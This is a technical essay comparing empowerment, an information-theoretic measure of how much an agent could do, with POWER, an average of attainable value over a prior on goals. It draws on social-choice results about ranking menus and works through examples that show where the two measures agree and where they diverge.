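# Hidden Modeling Choices in Empowerment as a Substitute for a Prior over Goals

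## Empowerment, and the goal-averaging measure it is meant to replace

Empowerment measures how much an agent could do from its current situation. Formally, it is the capacity, in bits, of the channel from the agent's actions to its later observations, so it is higher when the agent's actions could have more effect on what it later senses. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed it as a general utility function for animals and artificial agents. Other researchers have since used it to rate the abilities of AI agents, and as an objective for AI assistants meant to give people more control over their surroundings.

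The main alternative, POWER, comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). POWER rates a situation by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of goals. Someone has to choose that range and assign each goal a probability, which gives a goal distribution, or prior over goals. A large part of empowerment's appeal is that nobody has to specify one. Empowerment might not involve a goal distribution at all, or it might contain an implicit one, and determining which is true requires some formal tools.

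### States, actions and policies

Both measures start from the same model of the world. A state describes everything in the world at one moment. In each state the agent has some actions to choose from, and a transition function gives the probability of every possible next state, given the current state and the action. These probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. Adding a reward function and a discount factor gives a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The reward function assigns a number to each state, and the discount factor $\gamma$, which is between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random.

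A room with one lamp and one switch is about the smallest example. There are two states, lamp on and lamp off, and the agent has two actions, setting the switch up or down. The wiring is faulty, so the lamp follows the switch nine times in ten and does the opposite one time in ten. "Always up" and "toss a coin" are both policies.

### Entropy, mutual information, channel capacity

Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome before anyone sees it. For an outcome $X$ with probabilities $p(x)$ it is

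$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A lamp that is equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of 1 bit. A lamp that is on 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, since a guess of "on" is usually right. A lamp that is always on has an entropy of 0 bits.

Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty that goes away once the action is known: $I(A;X) = H(X) - H(X\mid A)$. Suppose the agent sets the bad switch up or down equally often. The lamp is then on half the time, so its state has 1 bit of uncertainty. Because of the wiring, 0.47 bits remain once the switch position is known, so the action carries 0.53 bits about the lamp. If the agent instead chooses "up" nine times in ten, the lamp is on 82% of the time and its entropy is 0.68 bits. Subtracting the same 0.47 leaves 0.21 bits. If the agent always chooses "up", the action carries no information about the lamp, although the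 lamp still varies.

Channel capacity is the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input. For the bad switch it is 0.53 bits, which the agent reaches by choosing each input equally often. For a perfect switch it is 1 bit, and for a disconnected one it is 0. Capacity depends only on the wiring, but mutual information also depends on how often the agent chooses each input. Klyubin and colleagues add that mutual information is symmetric between its two variables, so by itself it cannot distinguish cause from effect, whereas capacity assumes full control over the input and so has a direction, from input to output.

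### Empowerment defined

Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's body and surroundings as a channel of this sort. The input is a sequence of $n$ actions, $A^n = (A_t, \ldots, A_{t+n-1})$. The output is what the agent's sensor reads when the sequence is over, $O_{t+n}$. From a starting state $s$, the $n$-step empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; O_{t+n} \mid s).$$

The number of steps $n$ is the horizon. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over whole action sequences. The measure is open-loop because the agent fixes its sequence in advance and doesn't look at its sensor along the way. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has zero empowerment, while an agent that can reliably produce either of two distinguishable readings has 1 bit.

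In a deterministic world the formula collapses to a count. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the derivation. If every action sequence leads to exactly one reading, then knowing the sequence removes all uncertainty about the reading, and $H(O\mid A) = 0$. What remains to maximize is $H(O)$, the entropy of the reading itself. Entropy is largest when all the possible readings are equally likely, and the agent can make them so: it picks one sequence for each reading it is able to produce, and chooses evenly among those. Hence

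$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}_n(s)|,$$

where $\mathcal{R}_n(s)$ is the reachable set, the distinct readings that the agent can bring about within the horizon. A reading that only one sequence produces adds as much to the count as one that fifty sequences produce.

The first example in the 2005 paper is an infinite square grid, where an agent that senses its own position can step in four directions or stay put. After $n$ steps it can be in any of $2n^2+2n+1$ cells, which is 5 cells after one step, 13 after two and 61 after five. Its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of that count, or 2.32, 3.70 and 5.93 bits. When actions have random outcomes, counting reachable cells does not give the capacity in general, and researchers compute it numerically, usually with the iterative Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

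### What an agent could do and what it does

The definition of empowerment does not depend on how the agent behaves. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare the procedure to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. A person who never touches the bad switch still has 0.53 bits of empowerment in that room.

"Empowerment" also refers to a second, related quantity. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) follows Philippe Capdepuy in distinguishing the original measure, called potential empowerment, from effective empowerment, which is the information that a particular policy actually transmits to the future. Potential empowerment is the highest effective empowerment possible from a given state. The person who ignores the switch has an effective empowerment of zero. In the paper's example of a hiker, potential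 empowerment favors climbing to the peak, from which many trails lead down, while effective empowerment favors setting off down the trails.

Effective empowerment is the kind one can estimate from records of behavior. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, do this for AI agents that act through text. They average, over the states an agent visits, the information its next action carries about the state a random number of steps later. Taken literally, this measure is zero for a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, however skilled the policy is, so a low score can mean that an agent is helpless or merely that it is consistent. "Empowerment" without an adjective usually means potential empowerment, and the claim that empowerment is free of goals is strongest for that kind, since a real agent's behavior normally has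 some goal behind it.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues wanted to know whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals, so they needed a definition of power. They adopted a view from philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, a goal is a reward function $R$, and the ability to achieve it from state $s$ is the optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$, the largest expected sum of discounted rewards that any policy can collect. Averaging this value over goals follows almost directly from the definition, since a state that is good for only one goal shows luck or specialization rather than power.

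With $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution over reward functions, their formula is

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

The measure subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and cannot change that. The fraction in front scales the sum, which would otherwise grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The result is a weighted average of future rewards under the best policy for each goal, averaged over goals.

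Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A dead end, where the agent stays forever, has a POWER of 1/2, the mean of a single draw. If a state has $k$ exits, each leading in one step to a different place where the agent can remain, the agent goes to the place with the highest of the $k$ rewards. That reward averages $k/(k+1)$, or 2/3 for two exits and 3/4 for three. The empowerment of these states is $\log_2 k$ bits, or 1 bit for two exits and 1.58 for three. The two measures use different scales but rank the states in the same order, which suggests that counting outcomes and averaging over goals are somewhat related.

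The order depends on $\mathcal{D}$, though, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. If $\mathcal{D}$ puts all its probability on a reward function that gives reward only in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER of any state. To avoid relying on a single distribution, they take one, shuffle which states get which rewards in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions favor each of two states. If one state offers a copy of everything the other offers, at least as many versions favor it as favor the other. This result is about most distributions within such a family, so anyone who wants a number for POWER must still choose a distribution.

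### The case for leaving goals out

Empowerment's proponents started from the objection that a designer has to build and adjust a new utility function for every system and every task. Money in a bank account, social rank among chimpanzees and sugar around a bacterium each work as a utility for only one kind of creature. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) argue in *Empowerment* that all three stand for having more options, and that one can measure options from the agent's own perspective. They define what an agent does by what it perceives, without a "god's eye view". The agent needs only a model of how its actions affect its sensors.

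Salge and colleagues find empowerment attractive because it is local, universal and task-independent. "Local" means that it can be computed from knowledge of the nearby dynamics alone. Their AI Empowerment Hypothesis is that empowerment supplies "a task-independent motivation" and that the resulting behavior is "beneficial for a range of goal-oriented behaviour".

There is some evidence for this. In a 10-by-10 maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that cells with high 10-step empowerment tend to have a low average walking distance to every other cell, which makes them good places to wait before learning the destination. Nothing in the measure is specific to mazes. However, Salge and colleagues note that an agent that maximizes empowerment will not go to the state somebody wants if that state has low empowerment.

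Researchers still make this claim. Song and colleagues call empowerment a "goal-agnostic metric", and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes that no goal variable appears in its formula for empowerment. The claim is true of the formula. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, consider the absence of goals a defect, because a purely informational number does not clearly indicate what anyone can attain. They instead build a measure from an explicit set of possible goals.

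The hypothesis's phrase "a range of goal-oriented behaviour" is awkward because it is very close to the "range of goals" in the definition of power that Turner and colleagues adopted, where the next step was to specify the range. Anyone who wants to show that empowerment is useful for goals seems to face the same step. To explain why their metric should track general ability, Song and colleagues cite a result that assumes rewards are spread uniformly over states. Ji and colleagues prove a related guarantee for worlds with a finite list of states and a reward prior that favors no state, and show that it can fail for priors that favor some states. These results don't put goals into the definition of empowerment, but they suggest that its usefulness depends on which goals one has in mind.

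### What each measure needs before it gives a number

Set side by side, the inputs look like this.

| What someone has to fix | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| States and transition probabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Actions | Yes | Yes |
| Horizon | Number of steps $n$ | Discount factor $\gamma$ |
| Reaction to feedback | Open-loop or closed-loop | Always closed-loop, since a policy responds to the current state |
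| Sensor map | Yes | No separate map; rewards attach to states |
| Resolution | How finely observations differ | How finely states differ |
| Goal distribution | No | Yes |

Closed-loop means the agent may choose each action based on what it has observed so far. The sensor map determines which states of the world produce the same observation and so count as one outcome. Coarse-graining lowers the resolution by merging distinct outcomes into one.

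The last row shows the advertised difference, and the rows above it get less attention, even from people who know the measure well. Salge and colleagues write that empowerment keeps the same structure in most situations "apart from minor niche-dependent parameters", but grant in the same chapter that several choices in applying it can affect the result. A year later, *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) required, among other things, that a good measure of this type work for many kinds of body "without external tuning". The natural defense, which covers some of the choices better than others, is that the agent's body fixes them, so no outsider has to. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) describes empowerment as holding regardless of the final goal, but warns that if someone outside the agent defines the states, maximizing empowerment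 may fit the agent to the quirks of that definition.

One can test how minor the parameters are by holding the world fixed, changing one modeling choice, and checking whether two situations swap places in the ranking. Such a swap is called a reversal. For example, suppose one room has a lamp that the agent can set to any of four colors, another has a plain white lamp and a keyboard of eight notes, and the agent can take one action. If its sensors report both light and sound, the first room gives 2 bits of empowerment and the second gives 3. If they report only light, the first still gives 2 bits but the second gives none, even though neither room has changed.

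A reversal shows that the modeling choice matters, but not what sort of choice it is. The next step is to look for a goal distribution that would produce the same ranking. In the two rooms, removing every goal about sound from the average would produce the same reversal. But a distribution tailored to a single pair of situations proves very little because, as the dead end showed, the right distribution can rank almost any situation first. The distribution has to follow from the modeling choice by a rule that one could state before seeing which situations will be compared.

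Some reversals will fail that test and still have a familiar explanation. Two agents with the same goals can differ in patience, which POWER represents separately from goals with the parameter $\gamma$. They can also differ in skill. Turner and colleagues observe that some policy has the reader buying the winning lottery ticket, though it seems wrong to say that the reader has the power to win. They therefore also define a version of POWER in which the agent uses the best policy it knows instead of the best one that exists. A modeling choice in empowerment may similarly be an assumption about timing or skill. If it matches neither a goal distribution nor such an assumption, the ranking it produces needs some other justification.

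## When counting reachable outcomes is the same as averaging over goals

In a deterministic world, empowerment has a matching goal distribution. Each action sequence leads to exactly one outcome, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach. A simple average over goals produces the same count.

### Equal probability for every target

Fix a horizon and list the $N$ outcomes that could be in place when it arrives. Let each goal have the form "end in outcome $x$", with probability $1/N$. Average attainment is the probability of reaching the target when trying to, averaged over the $N$ targets. Without chance, the agent is certain to succeed if the target is in its reachable set and certain to fail if it isn't. From situation $s$, average attainment is therefore

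$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \mathbf{1}[x\in\mathcal{R}_n(s)] = \frac{|\mathcal{R}_n(s)|}{N} = \frac{2^{\mathfrak{E}_n(s)}}{N}.$$

$N$ is the same for every situation, so whichever of two situations has more empowerment also has higher average attainment. An agent that can reach three outcomes out of ten has 1.58 bits of empowerment and attains 30% of its possible goals. An agent that can reach four has 2 bits and attains 40%. Adding outcomes that are unreachable from both situations raises $N$ and shrinks both averages by the same factor, so it doesn't change which situation ranks higher. The set of outcomes must be finite, because no uniform prior exists over infinitely many outcomes, such as all the cells of the infinite grid that Klyubin and colleagues used. Any finite block of cells that contains both reachable sets is enough for the comparison.

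One can state the rule "equal probability for every outcome" before knowing which situations will be compared, so this prior isn't tailored to a particular pair.

### Random rewards

Goals can also be a matter of degree. When rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, as they were for the exits, the best of $k$ averages $k/(k+1)$. It is below $r$ only if all $k$ rewards are, which has probability $r^k$, and so

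$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } k] = \int_0^1 (1-r^k)\,dr = 1-\frac{1}{k+1} = \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

This rises with $k$, so the ranking again matches the count, provided that reward depends only on where the agent ends up.

Under any prior that stays the same when outcomes swap labels, not just the uniform distribution, the expected best reward depends only on how many outcomes the agent can reach. Adding an outcome never lowers the expected best reward, and raises it whenever the new outcome has some chance of having a higher reward than all the others. Turner and colleagues note that shuffling independent, identically distributed rewards doesn't change their distribution, so their results about most shuffled versions of a distribution hold for these distributions without the "most". Ji and colleagues prove their guarantee for normally distributed rewards, which are another example of such a prior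 if every state's reward has the same variance.

The scores themselves look quite different:

| Reachable outcomes | Empowerment (bits) | Average attainment, $N=10$ | Mean best reward, uniform | Mean best reward, standard normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.42 |

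### Unequal weights

Suppose that situation A can lead to outcomes $a$, $b$ and $c$, and situation B to $d$ and $e$. For example, the agent might be able to set a lamp to one of three colors in A, and leave a door open or shut in B. Empowerment is 1.58 bits in A and 1 bit in B. With a uniform prior over the five targets, average attainment is 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B.

Someone who cares more about the door might give $a$, $b$ and $c$ a weight of 0.1 each, and $d$ and $e$ a weight of 0.35 each. Average attainment is then 0.3 in A and 0.7 in B, so the order reverses. It doesn't take weights this lopsided. B moves ahead as soon as each door outcome has more than one and a half times the weight of each lamp outcome. (If A could also lead to $d$ and $e$, no weights could put B ahead.)

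Empowerment has no input for these weights. In a deterministic world, it gives the same ranking as assuming that the lamp and the door are equally important. Its defenders can fairly reply that they never made that assumption, but anyone who rejects equal weights still has a reason to disagree with the ranking.

### Menus and future tastes

Economists have studied the very similar problem of how to rank menus. A menu, or opportunity set, is a collection of options from which a person will later choose one. In a deterministic world, the reachable set is a menu of outcomes. Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy observe that in much of this literature, freedom of choice has value mainly because people don't yet know what preferences they will have when they choose.

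Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, worked out which rankings of menus fit that explanation. They are the ones that a formula of this form can reproduce:

$$V(M) = \sum_{s} \max_{b\in M} U(b,s).$$

Here $M$ is a menu, each $s$ is a taste that the person might have, and $U(b,s)$ is how much someone with taste $s$ likes option $b$. The person learns their taste and then picks the best option on the menu. If the tastes are equally likely, $V$ is proportional to the expected best utility, which is an average over goals.

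For a finite set of options, the ranking has to be complete and transitive, and it has to rank a menu at least as high as any part of it. Also, if adding an option improves a menu, adding it to any smaller part of that menu must be an improvement too. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, call a version of this condition contraction consistency. A ranking that valued a right glove only on menus with a left glove would violate this condition, since a person who will take only one item has no use for the pair.

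Ranking menus by their number of options satisfies the conditions of Kreps's theorem, because any two counts can be compared, a menu never has fewer options than a part of it, and a new option adds one to the count whatever else is on the menu. The theorem therefore guarantees that some set of tastes reproduces this ranking, even if the person ranking the menus never considered tastes.

### Three axioms that lead to counting

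Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, arrived at it that way. To compare how much freedom menus offer, they began with three axioms. Indifference between no-choice situations means that all one-option menus rank equally. Strict monotonicity means that a two-option menu ranks above either option alone. Independence means that adding the same new option to two menus never changes which ranks higher, or whether they tie.

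The lamp and door example shows how these axioms force us to rank menus by counting their outcomes. The menus $\{a\}$ and $\{d\}$ tie because neither offers a choice. Adding $b$ to both gives a tie between $\{a,b\}$ and $\{d,b\}$. The menus $\{b\}$ and $\{e\}$ also tie, and adding $d$ to both gives a tie between $\{b,d\}$ and $\{d,e\}$. So $\{a,b\}$ ties with $\{d,e\}$. By strict monotonicity $\{b,c\}$ beats $\{b\}$, and adding $a$ to both puts $\{a,b,c\}$ above $\{a,b\}$, and therefore above $\{d,e\}$. A therefore wins without any reference to goals.

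With weights of 0.1 and 0.35, ranking menus by total weight satisfies strict monotonicity, since every weight is positive, and independence, since a new option adds the same amount to both sides. It violates only indifference between no-choice situations, because $\{d\}$ scores 0.35 and $\{a\}$ scores 0.1. That axiom therefore forces the weights to be equal, and without it any positive weights are admissible.

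Still, the axiom seems reasonable. *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004) explains that a person with only one option has no real choice. For much the same reason, empowerment is zero when only one outcome is reachable. One can accept this and still think that some outcomes matter more than others, but only by giving up independence. For example, one could score every one-option menu at zero and every larger menu by its total weight. Then $\{a\}$ and $\{d\}$ tie, but adding $b$ to both gives 0.2 and 0.45, which violates independence. With independence, the tie between one-option menus implies that every outcome counts the same.

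Amartya Sen rejected the axiom itself. In an example that Barberà and colleagues discuss, one person can only hop home on one leg and another can only walk home. Sen found it absurd to call them equally free, because people would rather walk. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden used a related idea to prove an impossibility result. They proposed that adding an option should increase freedom if some reasonable person would prefer it to everything already on the menu, and otherwise should make no difference. Suppose every reasonable person would rather walk than hop. Then adding "walk" to the menu $\{\text{hop}\}$ increases freedom, but adding "hop" to $\{\text{walk}\}$ doesn't. The menu with both options therefore offers more freedom than $\{\text{hop}\}$ and the same freedom as $\{\text{walk}\}$, so the two one-option menus can't offer equal freedom, as the axiom requires them to.

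Counting reachable outcomes is a flawed guide to usefulness because an outcome that nobody would ever aim for adds as much to the count as any other. Adding such an outcome to a situation with only one reachable outcome raises empowerment from 0 to 1 bit, whereas a goal distribution could give it no weight.

### Options that are nearly the same

Pattanaik and Xu themselves regarded counting as naive and thought independence was the axiom to give up. In their example, as van Hees recounts it, the menus $\{\text{train}\}$ and $\{\text{blue car}\}$ tie. Independence implies that adding a red car to both preserves the tie, but a train and a red car seem to offer more freedom than two cars that differ only in color.

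An average over goals can account for this without any measure of similarity. If a traveler is equally likely to want a train or a car, and doesn't care about color, then $\{\text{train}, \text{red car}\}$ satisfies both goals, while $\{\text{blue car}, \text{red car}\}$ satisfies only one. Each outcome alone also satisfies one, so giving individual outcomes equal weight isn't enough to produce counting. The goals must also overlap evenly, so that no pair of outcomes has more goals in common than another pair does. Van Hees proves a parallel result about distance, that counting is compatible with a similarity-sensitive version of independence only if all options are equally dissimilar.

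Sen thought the trouble came from ignoring preferences. Other economists tried to measure diversity instead. Marlies Ahlert measured the space that a menu's options span, and Eckehard Rosenbaum measured the distance between the two options farthest apart. By either standard, people who may express only the two most extreme political opinions have as much freedom of speech as people who may also express everything in between. Van Hees finds this odd, but Ahlert accepted it, arguing that extreme opinions matter most for freedom of speech.

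Pattanaik and Xu later proposed sorting options into groups of similar ones and counting the groups. The two cars then count as one option, and in empowerment a coarser sensor map or resolution can group outcomes in the same way. But this method ignores degrees of similarity. A blue train and a red bus count as two options, just as a blue train and a glass of red wine do.

Van Hees tried to make the degree of difference matter by changing independence. When a new option is added to two tied menus, the menu farther from it should rank higher. A menu that is already ahead should stay ahead if the new option is at least as far from it as from the other. These conditions lead to a contradiction if distance means distance to the nearest member. Put four options at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line. The menus $\{1\}$ and $\{4\}$ tie. Option 3 is farther from 1 than from 4, so $\{1,3\}$ beats $\{3,4\}$.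 Option 2 is one step from both of these menus, so $\{1,2,3\}$ beats $\{2,3,4\}$. By the same reasoning, adding option 2 first and then option 3 reverses the ranking.

Ian Carter disputes the premise of all these repairs, arguing that diversity has no bearing on how free someone is. That may be a good defense of counting as a measure of freedom, but it is less helpful if empowerment is meant to predict how well an agent could pursue its goals, since a second car of another color rarely helps an agent do so.

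### Same ranking, different numbers

In a deterministic world, empowerment and a symmetric goal average rank any two situations the same way, but they can rank gambles differently. Suppose an agent can either move to a situation with four reachable outcomes or toss a coin that leads to one reachable outcome or eight. The safe move gives 2 bits of empowerment, and the coin toss gives 1.5 bits on average. With ten possible targets, average attainment is 0.4 for the safe move and 0.45 for the coin toss. An agent that maximizes expected empowerment therefore chooses the safe move, while one that maximizes average attainment tosses the coin. This difference matters in practice because the empowerment-seeking policy that Ji and colleagues define averages bits over the states the agent might enter.

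The uniform prior over single targets ranks situations the same way as bits, but not gambles between them. With three possible outcomes, another goal distribution matches bits on both. It gives about 58% of the probability to goals that only one outcome satisfies and about 42% to goals that either of two outcomes satisfies, divided equally within each group. Average attainment is then 0.47, 0.81 and 1 for one, two and three reachable outcomes, which is one third of the number of bits plus a constant. Nehring (1999) studied bets whose prizes are menus and proved that the goals behind such preferences are unique if every goal is either met or not met. Taking the logarithm therefore affects which goals fit once an agent averages over gambles, even though it doesn't change the ranking of situations.

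### Many goal distributions for one ranking

Without gambles, the goals are far from unique. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, illustrate the problem with a person who always prefers the longer menu. Two quite different sets of tastes explain this person's ranking of menus made from $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$:

| Taste | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
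|---|---|---|---|
| Only $b_1$ will do | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only $b_2$ will do | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only $b_3$ will do | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $b_1$, then $b_3$, then $b_2$ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| $b_2$, then $b_1$, then $b_3$ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| $b_3$, then $b_2$, then $b_1$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With the "only" tastes, Kreps's formula gives totals of 1, 2 and 3 for menus of one, two and three options. With the ordered tastes, it gives 3, 5 and 6. Both sets of tastes rank menus purely by the number of options, although they have no taste in common. The ordered tastes don't even give all orderings equal weight, since none of them ranks the options in the order $b_1$, $b_2$, $b_3$.

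Probabilities are just as hard to recover, because they always appear multiplied by how much is at stake. The weights of 0.1 for the lamp and 0.35 for the door could mean that some goals are more likely than others, or that all five goals have a probability of 0.2, with 0.5 at stake for each lamp outcome and 1.75 for each door outcome. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, complains that models in Kreps's style in general can't separate tastes from beliefs about tastes. Ahn and Sarver show that also observing what people later choose from their menus makes it possible to identify the probabilities. Potential empowerment provides no such evidence, because its definition leaves out what the agent actually does.

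Dekel and colleagues add lotteries to the menu, which narrows down the tastes, though not directly their probabilities. Suppose a menu contains $b_1$ and an even chance of $b_2$ or $b_3$, and someone adds an even chance of $b_1$ or $b_2$. With the "only" tastes, the total stays at 2 because the new lottery is never better than the existing options. With the ordered tastes, it rises from 4.5 to 5 because the person who ranks $b_2$ first and $b_1$ second now has a better option. Goal distributions that agree on every deterministic menu can therefore disagree when an action has an uncertain result.

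## Why the match fails when outcomes are uncertain

When actions have uncertain results, choosing an action means choosing a lottery, which is a probability distribution over outcomes. The reachable set then contains lotteries instead of single outcomes, like the menus Dekel and colleagues studied. The goal average works much as before, except that for each goal the agent picks the lottery with the highest expected reward. Even in small examples, empowerment and the goal average disagree.

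### Two reliable buttons or three unreliable ones

Consider two drinks machines. The reliable machine has buttons for tea and coffee that always work, and it never gives soup. The unreliable machine has buttons for tea, coffee and soup. Each button gives the right drink 80% of the time and each of the wrong drinks 10% of the time. The agent presses one button, and its sensor reports which drink comes out.

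The reliable machine gives 1 bit of empowerment. On the unreliable machine, the best an agent can do is press all three buttons equally often, which makes the drinks equally likely and gives an entropy of $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. Once the button is known, the remaining uncertainty is

$$0.8\log_2\frac{1}{0.8} + 2\times 0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.1} = 0.92 \text{ bits},$$

so the empowerment is 0.66 bits. Now suppose that customers are equally likely to want each of the three drinks. Average attainment is 0.67 on the reliable machine and 0.8 on the unreliable one. Switching from empowerment to average attainment therefore reverses the ranking.

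The two measures disagree whenever the three-button machine's accuracy is between 67% and about 90%, so the example doesn't need much tuning. They disagree because errors reduce capacity by a larger percentage than they reduce attainment. If a two-button machine gives the wrong drink 1% of the time, customers who want one of its drinks succeed 1% less often, but its capacity drops by 8%.

A goal distribution ranks the reliable tea-and-coffee machine above the unreliable one, as empowerment does, if more than 80% of customers want tea or coffee. But no distribution over single-drink goals can match empowerment's ranking once we add two more reliable machines, one offering tea and soup and the other coffee and soup. Empowerment gives each of these 1 bit too, so it ranks all three reliable machines above the unreliable one. To match that ranking, each reliable machine would need an average attainment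 above 0.8, for a total above 2.4. Their total is always 2, because each customer's drink is available on exactly two of the three.

More flexible goals can produce the same ranking as empowerment. Suppose every customer accepts two of the three drinks, for example anything but soup. Every reliable machine offers at least one acceptable drink, so it always satisfies these customers, while the unreliable machine satisfies them 90% of the time. The reliable machines therefore rank higher, as they do under empowerment. This example rules out only the simplest goal distributions, and ruling out all of them requires a different example.

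### A fault that changes the order

This time there are four drinks and two machines with two buttons each. The tea-and-coffee machine always dispenses the chosen drink, so it provides 1 bit of empowerment. The soup-and-cocoa machine dispenses the wrong one of its two drinks 1% of the time, so it provides 0.92 bits.

Now both machines develop the same fault. Half the time, they dispense tea whatever the customer presses.

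On the soup-and-cocoa machine, tea can only come from the fault, so the sensor reading shows whether the fault occurred. In the half of cases without a fault, the machine works as before, so its overall capacity is half of 0.92 bits, or 0.46 bits.

On the tea-and-coffee machine, tea might come from the fault or from the tea button. If the agent presses "coffee" with probability $x$, coffee comes out with probability $x/2$, and pressing "coffee" leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the drink. The mutual information between button and drink is $h(x/2) - x$, where $h(p)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p$. It is largest at $x = 0.4$, at $0.72 - 0.40 = 0.32$ bits. Ji and colleagues analyze the same channel while proving a different point, and also find that mutual information is largest when the agent takes the uncertain action two fifths of the time.

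| | Tea-and-coffee machine | Soup-and-cocoa machine |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment without the fault | 1 bit | 0.92 bits |
| Empowerment with the fault | 0.32 bits | 0.46 bits |
| Average attainment without the fault | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| Average attainment with the fault | 0.375 | 0.373 |

The fault reverses the ranking by empowerment but not the ranking by average attainment, and no other goal distribution would have done better. Take any reward function $R$ over drinks, and let $V_R(M)$ be the best expected reward on machine $M$ without the fault. With the fault, the best expected reward is

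$$\tfrac{1}{2}R(\text{tea}) + \tfrac{1}{2}V_R(M).$$

Averaging over any distribution of reward functions gives half of the machine's old score plus half of the average reward for tea. The second term is the same for both machines, so whichever machine scored higher before the fault also scores higher after it. Since empowerment changes the order, no prior over rewards for the final outcome can reproduce its ranking in general. Rescaling the average doesn't help, because the argument depends only on the order of the scores.

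Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007), in *Supplement to “Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space”*, show that a ranking of menus of lotteries comes from adding up best expected utilities, with positive weights, exactly when it meets four conditions. The ranking must be complete and transitive, it must satisfy a continuity condition, and adding options must never make a menu worse. The fourth condition, independence, requires that mixing two menus with the same third menu, in the same proportions, preserves their order. It differs from Pattanaik and Xu's axiom of the same name. Capacity satisfies the first three conditions but violates independence, because the fault mixes both machines with a menu that contains only tea, and this changes their order. Allowing negative weights, which would represent a dislike of flexibility, would not help, because independence is necessary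 for those too.

Excluding luck from power doesn't explain the size of the tea-and-coffee machine's drop in capacity. It is reasonable to say that a customer who gets tea from a machine that gives tea to everybody is lucky rather than powerful. But if we subtract from each customer's expected reward whatever they would get by pressing buttons at random, the half that comes from the fault cancels, so the fault cuts this gain by exactly half on both machines. Capacity falls by half on the soup-and-cocoa machine, but by about two thirds on the tea-and-coffee machine.

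A goal that refers to more than the drink, such as wanting tea *because one pressed the tea button*, would restore the match. Letting the goal distribution change from one situation to another would also restore it, but then the distribution could produce any ranking.

### Empowerment as a radius

There is a geometric description of what capacity measures. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

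$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

which is the penalty, in bits, for forecasting the probabilities $q$ when the true ones are $p$. It is zero if the forecast is right and infinite if the forecast rules out something that can happen.

Suppose a forecaster has to publish one set of probabilities for the drink before learning which button the customer will press. The customer then presses the button that makes the forecast look worst. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment is the penalty under the best possible forecast:

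$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \min_q\,\max_{p\in\mathcal{R}(s)} D(p\,\|\,q).$$

Here $\mathcal{R}(s)$ is the set of reachable outcome distributions. The best forecast is the center of this set, and empowerment is its radius, the distance from the center to the farthest distribution. The theorem extends lemmas by Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine. Ji and colleagues state it for an agent that reacts to what happens and whose outcome is measured after a random delay, but the underlying identity holds for any channel, including a single button press.

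For the tea-and-coffee machine without the fault, the center is 50% tea and 50% coffee, and each button's distribution is 1 bit away. With the fault, the center moves to 80% tea and 20% coffee, and both buttons' distributions are 0.32 bits away. The forecaster does fairly well by expecting tea, since both buttons often produce it. For the faulty soup-and-cocoa machine, the center is 50% tea, 25% soup and 25% cocoa. The forecaster gets the share of tea exactly right, but has no way to tell whether the other drink will be soup or cocoa.

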